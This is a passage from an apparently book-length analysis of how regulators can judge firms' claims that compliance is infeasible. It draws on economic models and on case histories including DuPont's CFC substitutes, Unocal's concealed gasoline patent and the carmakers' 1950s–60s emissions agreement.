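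Patents also affect whether Alder gains by speaking. If Birch can copy the burner freely, both firms comply for $15 a heater and Alder loses $4.8 million a year by speaking. With a patent, Alder could charge a royalty, and about $6.50 a heater would leave it no worse off than without the rule. At $45, Birch would pay $60 in all, the same as for its own solution, and Alder would collect $9.4 million in royalties on top of its $40.8 million. The regulator would prefer a low royalty because it keeps heaters cheap, but if the royalty is too low, Alder has no reason to come forward.

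### When firms expect their inventions to change the rule

In the heater example, Alder already has its burner. Puller asks whether a firm would develop such a technology if it knew that the regulator would respond. In his model, the regulator announces a standard, and the firms then do research to make compliance cheaper. The regulator sees the results and revises the standard to the level that is best for society, and then the firms compete for customers. Puller assumes that everyone knows everyone's costs, that one standard applies to all firms, and that buyers don't care whether the product is clean.

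An invention lowers the firm's own cost of compliance and leads the regulator to tighten the standard, which raises competitors' costs. But the tighter standard also applies to the inventor, a drawback that Puller calls the ratchet effect. Competitors may copy the invention, and the research costs money.

A monopolist has no rivals to burden, so a tighter standard is only an expense. In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist does no research if the regulator is free to revise the standard, and the regulator settles for removing 77 percent of the harm from each unit sold. If the regulator could commit to a standard in advance, the monopolist would do some research and the figure would be 90 percent. With two identical firms, the figures are 97 and 98 percent, so the regulator's freedom to revise makes almost no difference. Neither firm can safely hold back on research, because the other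 might do it and leave its rival facing a strict rule that it cannot meet cheaply.

Copying weakens this result. When 40 percent of each firm's progress leaks to the other, both do half as much research, and when 80 percent leaks they do none. The effect of unequal compliance costs depends on the size of the gap. If the gap is moderate, the lower-cost firm does almost no extra research, because the regulator would relax the standard to keep both firms in competition. If the gap is large, the lower-cost firm does a great deal of research in the hope of a standard that will drive its rival out. If the gap is larger still, the regulator prefers not to regulate. Puller warns that these results depend heavily on the costs and demand he assumed, so the percentages are only illustrative.

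The bottom row of the heater table has the same problem because Alder earns most when Birch closes, and a regulator may hesitate to adopt a rule that creates a monopoly. When the US Department of Energy set efficiency standards for refrigerators in 1998, it feared, according to Puller, that requiring the efficiency of the more advanced firm could raise antitrust concerns. Whirlpool had invested heavily in efficient models and then lobbied for stronger regulation, and a Maytag executive complained that Whirlpool saw regulation as a competitive weapon.

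These incentives are specific to standards. If the government taxes each ton of pollution instead, cheaper technology may lead it to lower the tax, which helps both the inventor and its competitors. Puller finds that tradable permits work in much the same way. A regulator who relies on a tax therefore cannot expect firms to show that compliance is possible just to burden their rivals.

### Can a regulator rely on rivals to tell the truth?

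In Puller's model, the regulator automatically sees what each firm has invented, but a real firm can build a clean heater and keep it secret. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the decision to disclose and tests the common belief that a decision-maker who listens to competing interests will learn everything relevant. In its model, the decision-maker can verify what the parties report, so they can mislead by withholding information but not by making false claims.

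They find that a well-informed and shrewd decision-maker may not need competing witnesses. If a regulator knows that Birch has tested a clean heater and would gladly publish a failure, it can treat Birch's silence as a sign that the heater passed. But the regulator has to know both what Birch wants and what it has tested, because a firm that has never looked for a solution is also silent.

Competition alone is generally not enough for a decision-maker who lacks this knowledge. It works better if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate this condition in a form that is easier to apply, which is that someone who can prove the truth must want it known, whatever the truth is. If compliance is expensive, the trade association will gladly prove it. If compliance is cheap for Alder and expensive for Birch, Alder has a reason to say so.

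The condition fails when compliance is cheap for everyone. In the heater table, if both firms can comply for $15, each loses $4.8 million a year from the rule, so neither has a reason to tell the regulator how easy compliance would be. An environmental group would want the regulator to know, but it has no test results. An industry may therefore be most united in calling a rule infeasible when the rule would cost very little. Its agreement is weak evidence of infeasibility, and in such a case the regulator has to look for a witness outside the industry.

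### Who is likely to come forward

Companies that supply control equipment have the clearest motive, since they earn money from the rule and don't pay to comply with it. In 1964, for example, California approved exhaust devices made by outside companies, which triggered a legal requirement for exhaust controls on new cars. The carmakers then said they could fit their own controls to 1966 models. Until a device was approved, they could delay the requirement by offering nothing. After the approval, refusing would only have sent business to the outside companies. These events don't show whether the carmakers had been hiding a solution or found one quickly once they had to.

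A supplier has a reason to exaggerate, and it may know little about the product that its device has to fit. Its admissions deserve more trust than its promises. In 1973, two catalyst suppliers shared General Motors' fears about mass production. This was evidence against interest, meaning testimony that would cost the witness money if believed, because a delay was likely to reduce the suppliers' sales.

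Late entrants, such as Honda, are also worth approaching. They have fewer factories to convert and fewer customers to lose, and a new standard makes their competitors' experience less valuable. An established firm can be in a similar position if it has already paid for the change. Chrysler favored a fuel economy standard higher than the American one of 27.5 miles per gallon in the 1980s, when General Motors and Ford generally opposed even that. Puller notes that Chrysler had by then given up much of its large-car business, so a strict standard would have cost it less.

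A firm that owns a patent on the solution may be the most eager to show that compliance is possible, but its solution may also be the most expensive to adopt. In the late 1980s the oil company Unocal began researching less-polluting gasoline, and it applied for a patent in December 1990. The California Air Resources Board was then writing a standard for cleaner gasoline and depended on refiners to tell it what would be affordable. In June 1991 Unocal gave the board results indicating that refiners could change certain properties of gasoline fairly cheaply. The board adopted its standard that November, and important parts of it overlapped with Unocal's patent application. Unocal then amended the application to match the standard more closely and received the patent in 1994.

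Unocal had not told the board about the patent application. In January 1995, about a year and a half before the standard took effect, it announced the patent and its plan to collect royalties, which left other refiners little time to find a way around the patent. They sued to invalidate it, but the courts ruled that Unocal could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed it. In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission accused Unocal of concealing its plans so that the board would adopt a standard that the patent covered.

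In Puller's account, the dispute was over the hidden patent, not whether the gasoline worked. But a 5.75-cent royalty changes whether a rule is affordable. Before relying on a volunteer's evidence, a regulator should ask the firm for a list of its patents and pending applications and a written commitment on what it will charge.

Firms with a replacement to sell may even support restrictions on their own products. DuPont, which had substitutes for CFCs in development, supported limits on the chemicals it had long sold. In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the EPA for failing to ban a pesticide that Syngenta had once patented and sold as the only supplier. Perlman (2019) argues in *For Safety or Profit?* that such conduct is routine and usually has a commercial explanation. Once a patent expires, other firms can sell the product cheaply. If the government bans it, customers have to buy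 something else, and the original maker may have a newer patented product ready.

Perlman tested this explanation on American limits for pesticide residue in food, known as tolerances. According to Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019), she examined changes to the limits from 1996 to 2015. After she accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics, the companies' financial interests still explained a significant part of the changes. Companies had also petitioned for stricter limits on their own less profitable products. In congressional testimony, she found that innovative companies had lobbied for rules that made it easier to remove older pesticides from the market.

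Her book, *Regulating Risk* (2023), attributes the pattern to the companies' control of information rather than their political power. When regulators must re-examine old products and treat missing data as a reason for caution, a company can get rid of a product by supplying damaging results or declining to pay for reassuring ones. Drug companies seem to do this less often. Since 2000, the Food and Drug Administration has received about 200 requests to determine whether a company stopped selling a drug because it was unsafe or ineffective. In nine of these, drug companies acted as her theory predicts, and in three they got the result they wanted.

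The warnings may still be true, because an old pesticide can be both unprofitable and dangerous. But a company's willingness to talk depends on what else it has to sell. While a patent protects the old product, its maker's silence is weak evidence about whether the product is safe or whether a replacement is possible. The best time for the regulator to ask is probably shortly before the patent expires, and it can look up that date.

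## DuPont and the substitutes for CFCs

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1986 it said that it could sell replacements in volume within about five years. That forecast depended on governments giving customers a reason to stop buying CFCs, and unlike Honda, DuPont had no finished product for anyone to test.

Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic circuits, because the chemicals don't burn and are not very toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised at the time to stop making CFCs if credible research showed they were a significant threat to health or the environment.

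### Substitutes without a market

CFCs were easier to replace in spray cans than in other uses. In 1975 the household products company S. C. Johnson announced that it would stop using CFC propellants, and other large companies followed. The alternatives cost much less, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), a history by people who worked on the phase-out. The United States banned nonessential uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978.

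Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder. DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air*, a study of the company's strategy, that DuPont's scientists identified several candidates, but all of them proved too toxic or too costly. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman in the late 1980s, wrote that the substitutes could never have competed because they cost more.

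In 1980 the EPA proposed to regulate the other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association of CFC makers and users, to resist the proposal. But regulation soon became less likely. By 1983 the National Academy of Sciences had cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont then withdrew its funding for research on substitutes.

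In 1983, nobody was selling substitutes for most uses of CFCs. DuPont had little reason to finish developing one, because customers would buy it only if a rule forced them to, and the EPA had no finished substitute to cite in support of such a rule.

### From a forecast to a factory

In May 1985 British scientists reported severe seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. The EPA began to consider further regulation. By June 1986, according to a chronology by the New Jersey Institute of Technology, CFC manufacturers were suggesting that safe substitutes might be possible at a high enough price. That month, two DuPont scientists, Joseph Steed and Mack McFarland, began an internal review. They concluded that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every case they modeled, and senior managers agreed that production should not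 rise above its existing level.

In a statement issued on 26 September 1986, DuPont supported an international agreement to limit CFC emissions. Joseph Glas, who ran its CFC business, wrote that neither the market nor regulation had given companies a reason to commercialize the substitutes. He thought that with the necessary incentives, "alternatives could be introduced in volume in a time-frame of roughly five years." The company would need that time to finish toxicity tests and build factories, and its customers would have to change their equipment. One alternative, CFC-22 (later renamed HCFC-22), was already in large-scale production, but many refrigerators would need a new design to use it.

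DuPont had offered to accept a cap, but its estimate that substitutes were five years away helped people who wanted much more, because a ban in ten years no longer looked reckless. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the EPA and environmental groups pushed for a complete phase-out within a decade, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30 years. The EPA also sought a second opinion from experts from five countries, whom it brought together in 1987. They estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram.

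Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs, on 16 September 1987. It froze consumption at the 1986 level from July 1990 and required cuts of 20 percent by mid-1994 and another 30 percent by mid-1999. The United States had asked for a 95 percent reduction. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported that a DuPont spokeswoman said the cuts were unnecessary because CFCs posed no imminent hazard. She expected substitutes in five to seven years, at two to five times the price of CFCs. The company had spent $15 million looking for them, presumably since restarting the research. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy estimated that the freeze alone would cost the United States $1 billion by 2000.

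That December the EPA proposed regulations to carry out the treaty. Lee Thomas, the agency's head, had earlier called for a 95 percent cut but now said new research had convinced him that 50 percent was enough to maintain ozone levels. The Alliance praised the proposal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

On 22 February 1988, Senators Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger challenged DuPont to keep its promise from the 1970s. Heckert replied on 4 March that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, an international team of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. On 24 March, Heckert told the senators that DuPont would stop making the most damaging CFCs. He gave no date, though Glas later spoke of the turn of the century in *Du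 Pont's position on CFCs* (1988).

The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that Thomas called the announcement "an unmistakable signal" that substitutes could be readily available in the near future. He went further than DuPont, which said only that it hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years. The company warned that if they were late, people might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in a breeze. In Congress, where a bill to go beyond the treaty was pending, a Senate aide said CFCs were "finished." Baucus told DuPont to press the other producers to follow, and Heckert's letter said the company was already encouraging them.

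In September 1988 DuPont announced that it would begin commercial production of a new refrigerant, HFC-134a, at Corpus Christi, Texas, in 1990. HFC-134a contains no chlorine and could replace CFC-12 in car air conditioners and refrigerators. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone* reported that DuPont put this market at about 40 percent of American CFC consumption. That same week Lee Thomas, the EPA administrator, called for a complete phase-out of CFCs.

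In September 1986, DuPont's estimate implied that CFC substitutes would be available in late 1991. A year later, the estimate had slipped to between 1992 and 1994. The Corpus Christi plant was due to open earlier than either forecast implied, although one new plant could not supply substitutes for every use of CFCs. A regulator who had treated the 1987 estimate as fixed would have allowed too much time for the chemical the plant was to make.

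### How this differed from Honda's engine

Honda could give the EPA cars whose exhaust the agency could measure, but DuPont had no comparable proof in 1986. Its chemists knew which molecules were promising, but not yet whether all of them were safe to breathe or how to make them cheaply. DuPont's statement was therefore weak evidence even against "not at all," one of the five kinds of infeasibility claim.

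DuPont's forecast was much better evidence about scale than Honda's engine. Honda could not have supplied engines to General Motors, but DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity in the mid-1970s and remained the largest producer. If its forecast was right, a large part of the market would have a supplier of substitutes.

Officials could see how much DuPont was spending, although they could not verify the forecast in a laboratory. Falkner reports that the company spent more than $30 million on research into alternatives in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. Building a factory was stronger evidence, because DuPont would lose the investment if the chemical failed or nobody bought it. Carmakers reduced that risk by jointly announcing that they would adopt HFC-134a as soon as it was available. Andersen and colleagues credit this announcement with giving producers the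 confidence to invest.

DuPont had made its forecast conditional on incentives, so governments could test it only by restricting CFCs. The treaty kept the risk fairly small by starting with a freeze and leaving the larger cuts for later. Its first reduction was due in mid-1994, near the end of the range DuPont had given in 1987, so the schedule was no faster than the industry thought possible.

Developing a successful substitute did not prove that customers were ready for it. Glas said in 1988 that American equipment worth more than $135 billion depended on CFCs. DuPont later planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, when American carmakers were only starting to introduce air conditioners that used the new refrigerant. About 140 million cars on the road still needed the old one for repairs. After the carmakers lobbied for relief, the US government asked DuPont to keep making CFCs for another year.

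### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont said it had followed the science. The timing supports this, since the company refused to act on 4 March 1988 and reversed itself nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported later that month. Older models had predicted ozone losses in the distant future, but the panel found that they were already happening over populated regions. McFarland had served on the panel, so someone at DuPont understood the findings well. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont official, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision.

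Other companies had the same findings, but most CFC users still opposed a phase-out. Falkner points out that the panel had not prescribed any policy, so DuPont could have defended the treaty's 50 percent cut as a reasonable precaution. The science also explains only part of the change in 1986. Steed and McFarland's review gave DuPont a reason to stop production from growing, but the company still saw no immediate danger at current levels.

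The threat of American regulation helps explain why DuPont wanted a treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe write that Steed and the director of the Alliance, Kevin Fay, thought strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless industry acted. After earlier regulation ended American sales of CFCs for spray cans, European companies kept selling them, and DuPont and the other American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. An international limit would apply to their competitors too.

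Maxwell and Briscoe emphasize profit most. DuPont's main CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. The loss of the aerosol market had left American producers with too many factories, and inflation-adjusted prices had stayed flat for more than a decade. The substitutes would be specialty chemicals, with higher prices and fewer competitors, because each required difficult engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment. Customers would pay the higher prices because the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but only if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs. Some observers also suspected that expiring patents had influenced DuPont, but its officials denied this.

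DuPont's support for limits on CFCs was close to raising rivals' costs, except that DuPont also expected to earn money from the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe think that the large producers gained together and that smaller ones, especially in developing countries, lost. They put the projected price of the substitutes at five to ten times that of CFCs, while DuPont's 1987 estimate was two to five times. The higher figure makes selling substitutes look more attractive, so their case depends somewhat on which estimate DuPont's managers were using.

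Falkner agrees that DuPont acted strategically, but he attributes its influence to what he calls technological power. Governments never seriously considered running their own search for substitutes, so the companies' research and investment decisions determined what officials thought was feasible. This gave DuPont influence beyond ordinary lobbying. He dates the key event to March 1988, when DuPont broke with the rest of the industry and made a complete phase-out politically possible. Maxwell and Briscoe instead place the turning point in 1986 and regard DuPont's 1988 promise as a faster version of a plan it had already adopted.

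Accounts also differ on whether DuPont broke with its industry in 1986. Falkner writes that DuPont single-handedly destroyed the industry's united front. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont worked through the Alliance to win over its customers and waited for the Alliance to announce its new position first. If they are right, the split in 1986 was mainly between American and European companies, and a regulator should not treat it as a case of one firm defying its industry. DuPont's announcement of March 1988 is closer to such a case, because it surprised and worried customers who had been the company's allies for years.

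Falkner doubts that the producers had any solution from which everyone gained. They had fought regulation for more than ten years, lost an established business and spent heavily on replacements. In his view, they could only delay regulation or shape it to suit themselves. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if one asks what DuPont was comparing a treaty with. It may have been better off under a treaty than under a strict American law, but worse off than if nobody had worried about ozone, which was no longer possible by 1986.

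The threat of domestic law and the hope of profit best explain DuPont's 1986 decision, while the new science explains why the company went further when it did. These mixed motives made its five-year estimate fairly credible. A company that only wanted to sell substitutes might have promised them sooner, but DuPont also wanted a slow transition, and a short estimate weakened its own argument for taking 20 or 30 years.

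### Did the announcements help to cause the treaty?

DuPont's 1986 statement helped the negotiations, although it did not start the process. Governments had signed a framework agreement on ozone in March 1985, and scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone losses two months later. DuPont was responding to regulation it already expected. But its support meant that negotiators had a rough date for substitutes and a large producer that accepted limits. Falkner thinks the negotiations succeeded in large part because the companies' attitudes changed, and Maxwell and Briscoe call DuPont's decision the critical moment of the controversy.

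DuPont's influence on the European companies was limited at first. They suspected DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and wanted to exploit it, and they accepted limits only if production could still grow somewhat. The French company Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Firms may see a competitor's forecast as an attempt to take their customers, even when the forecast is accurate.

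The 1988 announcements came after the treaty, but they affected its revision. Mike Harris of the British company ICI played down DuPont's promise, saying it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually disappear. The German company Hoechst endorsed a phase-out in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95 percent cut, and in April 1989 it set a target of 1995. Germany then pressed the rest of the European Community to move faster. In June 1990 governments meeting in London agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000.

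It is hard to say how much of this DuPont caused. Hoechst was also facing a Greenpeace campaign, and CFCs were much easier for it to give up because they brought in only 0.5 percent of its sales, compared with about 2 percent of DuPont's.

### A cleaning solvent made from citrus peel

In January 1988, Petroferm, a small Florida company, and the telecommunications company AT&T announced a substitute for CFC-113 that came much closer to demonstrating feasibility in the way Honda had. Electronics manufacturers used CFC-113 to wash off flux, a soldering residue that can cause faults in circuit boards. Chemical companies had warned that it would be harder to replace than the CFCs in refrigerators. Petroferm's solvent, Bioact EC-7, used terpenes, which are oils found in citrus peel. The EPA estimated that cleaning circuit boards with it instead of CFCs and chlorinated solvents could eliminate about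 10 percent of ozone-depleting substances worldwide and 20 percent in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

AT&T's involvement made the claim more convincing than a supplier's advertisement, because AT&T would have to deal with any faulty circuit boards. It also had a reason to look for an alternative, since the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had publicly named it in 1987 as one of the largest American emitters of CFCs. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Orange Rinds Help Save the Ozone* reported that AT&T had begun to use the solvent by February 1989. In the article, Petroferm's marketing manager claimed that the solvent worked better than CFCs and already competed on cost.

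Tests by other engineers supported the claim about cleaning. Osvalder (1990), in *Terpene vs. CFC Defluxing in Hybrid Circuits Manufacturing*, compared the solvent with CFC-113 and ethyl alcohol and found that it cleaned as well as the CFC or, in some cases, better. *Non-halogenated alternative cleaning agents* reports tests of five alternatives on copper circuit boards by Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory. Bioact EC-7 was one of two that effectively removed oils, greases and other common contaminants. Neither result settled the question of cost, and manufacturers using different solder or components still had reason to run their own trials. After terpene cleaners had replaced CFCs at several AT&T plants, Wong, Gillum and colleagues studied the cleaner's effect on high-lead solders in *Reactions of high lead solders with BIOACT EC-7R semi-aqueous cleaning reagent*.

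Other electronics companies developed similar cleaners or changed their soldering so that boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell 54 percent, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Petroferm's solvent did not cause all of that decline, but it was early proof that a difficult use of CFCs had a practical alternative.

The solvent CFC-113 also showed a weakness in relying on DuPont. The company's forecasts were about chemicals it might sell, and it had hoped to replace CFC-113 with one of its own products. Its customers found other methods, and DuPont lost what Maxwell and Briscoe describe as the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Similarly, most German makers of household refrigerators later chose hydrocarbons over the chemical industry's new refrigerants. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15 percent of the old uses of ozone-depleting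 substances had switched to other fluorinated chemicals. The rest had moved to different technologies, contained the chemicals or done without them. Regulators who want to know whether a substance can be replaced should therefore ask its users as well as its makers.

### Does the threat of a rule produce the demonstration?

DuPont's spending on research into CFC substitutes rose and fell with the threat of regulation. The company spent heavily in the late 1970s, stopped when the EPA lost interest, started again in 1986 and spent more once the Montreal Protocol existed. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, found a similar pattern across the industry, which makes DuPont's history less likely to be a coincidence.

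Dugoua identified 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs and counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned them. She compared these counts with those for molecules with similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Patents on the substitutes were few and showed no upward trend before the 1987 treaty. Afterwards, relative to the comparison group, patents rose by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent. A second method, which builds a closer comparison from a weighted mix of other molecules, gave smaller increases of about 135 and 180 percent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

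Her results are also evidence against the popular claim that the industry already had substitutes and agreed to the treaty because compliance was easy. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, she argues, they would have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty was signed. Instead, patents rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Chemists had known of the molecules for decades, but companies still had to learn how to make and use them.

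The patent counts cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from the effects of events soon afterward. The Ozone Trends Panel reported six months after the treaty, and DuPont promised its phase-out the same month. Dugoua checked whether consumer pressure could explain the increase and found that patents rose about as much for molecules not used in consumer appliances. The panel's findings may still have encouraged research by making stricter rules more likely, which would also be an effect of expected regulation.

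Petroferm's solvent fits this explanation less well. The Christian Science Monitor dated the start of the work to about 1983, when the threat of new American rules was weak. Frieherr reported in *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* (The Scientist, 1988) that the company's lead researcher had turned to it only in the previous two years. Both may be right if a small project grew once regulation looked likely. Either way, AT&T was discussing alternatives to CFC-113 at an industry workshop in August 1987, a month before the treaty.

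Companies may start looking for ways to comply before a government adopts a rule, but they have to believe that one is coming. DuPont restarted its research a year before the treaty, when it expected American regulation, and the larger increase in patents came after governments had committed themselves. If an agency waits for a finished substitute before proposing any limit, companies may stop funding the research, as DuPont did in the early 1980s.

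## Why firms hide what they can do

In the heater example, Alder gained from showing its burner because the stricter limit would hurt Birch more. When a rule would cost every firm about the same, a firm that proves it can comply only makes the expense come sooner. It may do better to delay the research, keep the result secret, or agree with its rivals that none of them will be the first to show that compliance is possible.

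### A game between an industry and its regulator

*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao 1988) analyzes carmakers' dealings with their regulator as a game. Carmakers face the ratchet effect, in which a firm that shows what it can do gives the regulator reason to demand more next time. The same effect appears in Puller's model. Prisoners of war also face it, since working hard shows the guards how much to demand.

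To illustrate such a game, suppose the five heater firms act as a single player that sells a million heaters a year and cannot raise its price. Suppose also that the limit is now 50 milligrams and that cutting it to 10 would be worth $40 per heater to the public.

1. The regulator keeps the limit at 50 for three years and promises a review. It doesn't know whether reaching 10 milligrams would cost $15 a heater or $120, and it thinks the two are equally likely.
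2. The industry does some research and learns that the cost is $15.
3. It either presents the cheap clean heater or reports that it has found nothing affordable.
4. The regulator sees the heater or the report, but not how hard the firms tried, and revises its estimate of the cost.
5. It adopts the 10-milligram limit if it expects compliance to cost less than $40 a heater.

If the industry presents the heater, the limit falls to 10 and the firms pay $15 million a year. If it reports failure, the regulator learns nothing, because an industry that really faced a cost of $120 would also report failure. The expected cost stays at $67.50, so the limit stays at 50. By reporting failure, the firms save $15 million a year, and society loses $25 million, the difference between the lower limit's benefit and its cost.

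The industry succeeds only because the regulator is unsure whether compliance is cheap. If p is the probability that it is, the expected cost is 15p + 120(1 − p), which drops below $40 once p is more than about 0.76. A regulator who was already 80 percent confident that compliance is cheap would tighten the limit whatever the firms reported, so the firms would gain nothing by hiding the heater.

The regulator could instead promise at the start not to change the limit for ten years, so that firms could innovate safely. But once a $15 heater exists, keeping the promise costs society $25 million a year, and the firms know that a later regulator will be tempted to break it.

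Firms can also avoid investing in compliance, so that they have no capability to hide. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, modeled rules that require heavy investment before they take effect. If firms reach the deadline without having invested, enforcing the rule can be very costly to society. If five firms had no legal heaters to sell, for example, the regulator would have to stop the sale of a million heaters or grant a delay, and the firms can foresee that it would grant the delay.

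Five real firms would find this harder than a single player would, because any one of them might stop cooperating. Collantes (2006), in *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate*, concluded from a model of the car industry that competition tends to prevent collusion, and that a regulator can take advantage of this. Puller's two competing firms could not safely hold back on research either. An industry that wants to hide what it can do therefore has a reason to make an agreement among its firms.

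### The carmakers' smog agreement

In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. The American carmakers' trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, responded by setting up a joint committee to direct the industry's work on emissions. In 1955 the carmakers signed a cross-licensing agreement, which they renewed until the end of the 1960s.

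The fullest account of what followed is a confidential Justice Department memorandum that recommended criminal charges, based on evidence given to a grand jury. Representative Phillip Burton published it in the Congressional Record in 1971, and the Senate Committee on Public Works reprinted it in the appendix to its 1973 hearings.

Under the agreement, each company could use the others' patents on emission devices without paying a royalty. If one company licensed an outsider's patent, the others could license it at the same rate. An inventor who approached one carmaker generally had to sign a waiver that allowed all of them to examine the device, so inventors could not get carmakers to bid against each other. The Justice Department's lawyers argued that the agreement removed the reward for finding a solution first and the penalty for falling behind.

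They also described understandings beyond patents that no company would publicize its own solution or install a device before the others. A Cadillac engineer told a colleague that an agreement required them to keep the devices secret until the industry made a joint announcement.

One of these devices was a valve that returned fumes from the crankcase (the lower part of the engine) to be burned. Experts attributed about a quarter of a car's pollution to these fumes. The valve was cheap, and carmakers had used it before the Second World War to keep dirt out of military engines. They fitted it to 1961 models only in California. A Ford manager reported that the company could put it on every 1962 model, and two smaller companies told the association they were willing to do so, but no company did. Carmakers installed the valve nationwide in the 1963 model year, after Senator Maurine Neuberger warned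 the industry that Congress might act.

Chrysler came closest to breaking with the other automakers. Its engineers had reduced exhaust emissions by adjusting the carburetor and spark timing. In 1961 Donald Diggs, a manager at DuPont, asked Charles Heinen, who ran Chrysler's emissions work, why the company did not seek California's approval for the system. Heinen replied that the rest of the industry would severely chastise Chrysler if it did.

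In early 1964 Chrysler nevertheless supplied Los Angeles County with about 1,000 cars that had the system, and the county decided to buy Chryslers whenever it could. Ford's president, Arjay Miller, wrote on an internal report, "I think Chrysler is playing us as suckers." According to the same report, Chrysler's managers were looking for a way to back off. In March Chrysler joined the other carmakers in announcing that they aimed to control exhaust emissions on 1967 models in California.

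Ford was already preparing to meet the California standard on its 1966 models. One of its internal papers recommended that "the 1967 goal remain our public posture." This comes close to proving that Ford made an infeasibility claim it did not believe, although it could have been working toward 1966 without being sure it would succeed. The industry moved its date up to 1966 only after California approved outside suppliers' devices.

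### What the government alleged and what no court decided

In January 1969 the Justice Department brought a civil suit, instead of criminal charges, against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. According to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the government accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* also reported an allegation that executives had lied when they said it was "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models.

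The parties settled after eight months of negotiation. In October 1969, before any witness had testified, Judge Jesse Curtis entered a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order. The companies admitted nothing, and the decree made no findings of fact or law. Burton and 17 other members of Congress had called for a public trial. New York City appealed, but the decree survived in *City of New York v. United States* (1970).

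Later suits did not settle the matter. In 1972, eighteen states asked the Supreme Court to hear their own conspiracy case directly, but the justices sent them to the lower courts. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (1973) ruled on claims by other plaintiffs, who had conceded that their case did not involve proving any specific delay.

The memorandum is therefore a prosecutor's case that the defendants never had a chance to answer in court. It is still strong evidence because much of it consists of the companies' own letters. The memorandum also rejects some of the accusations. It finds no adequate proof that the carmakers boycotted outside devices, since their own systems worked at least as well and cost no more.

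The best evidence of what the industry thought may be a private note by John Caplan of General Motors, a former chairman of the joint committee. In 1965 he reviewed Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* for a colleague. Caplan thought he could easily refute the charge that the industry had done no research. But he accepted that it had taken a common position, and he found it hard to answer the charge that companies installed controls only under pressure from legislators and the public.

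It is less clear how much sooner clean cars would have appeared without the agreement. Buyers would not pay extra for cleaner exhaust, so each company had a reason to do as little as possible even on its own. Executives also argued that sharing discoveries would solve the problem faster. That might justify pooling patents, but it does not explain why companies would hold back a crankcase valve they already had and no important patent covered.

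The decree prohibited the companies from agreeing to delay devices or restrict publicity about them, and required them to license their existing emission patents free to anyone. For ten years they could not exchange confidential technical information or make joint statements to regulators about whether they could comply, unless the agency authorized a joint statement in writing. The government could ask the court to extend both bans. The government agreed not to seek an extension, but in 1981 the court withdrew its approval of that decision because the Justice Department and the companies had not followed the required procedure, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

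### General Motors shows an electric car

On 3 January 1990, at the Los Angeles Auto Show, General Motors unveiled the Impact, a two-seat electric car. Roger Smith, its chairman, said the car could reach 60 miles an hour in 8 seconds and travel 124 miles on a charge. He also said it would cost about $30 a month more to run than a gasoline car, mainly because it needed a new $1,500 set of batteries every 20,000 miles. GM wanted a car it could produce and sell, and Smith thought the company was two-thirds of the way there.

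In September the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, adopted a rule requiring large carmakers to sell cars with no exhaust emissions. These cars had to make up 2 percent of each company's California sales in the 1998 to 2000 model years, 5 percent in 2001 and 2002, and 10 percent from 2003. A company that fell short could buy credits from another carmaker or pay a fine of $5,000 for each missing car.

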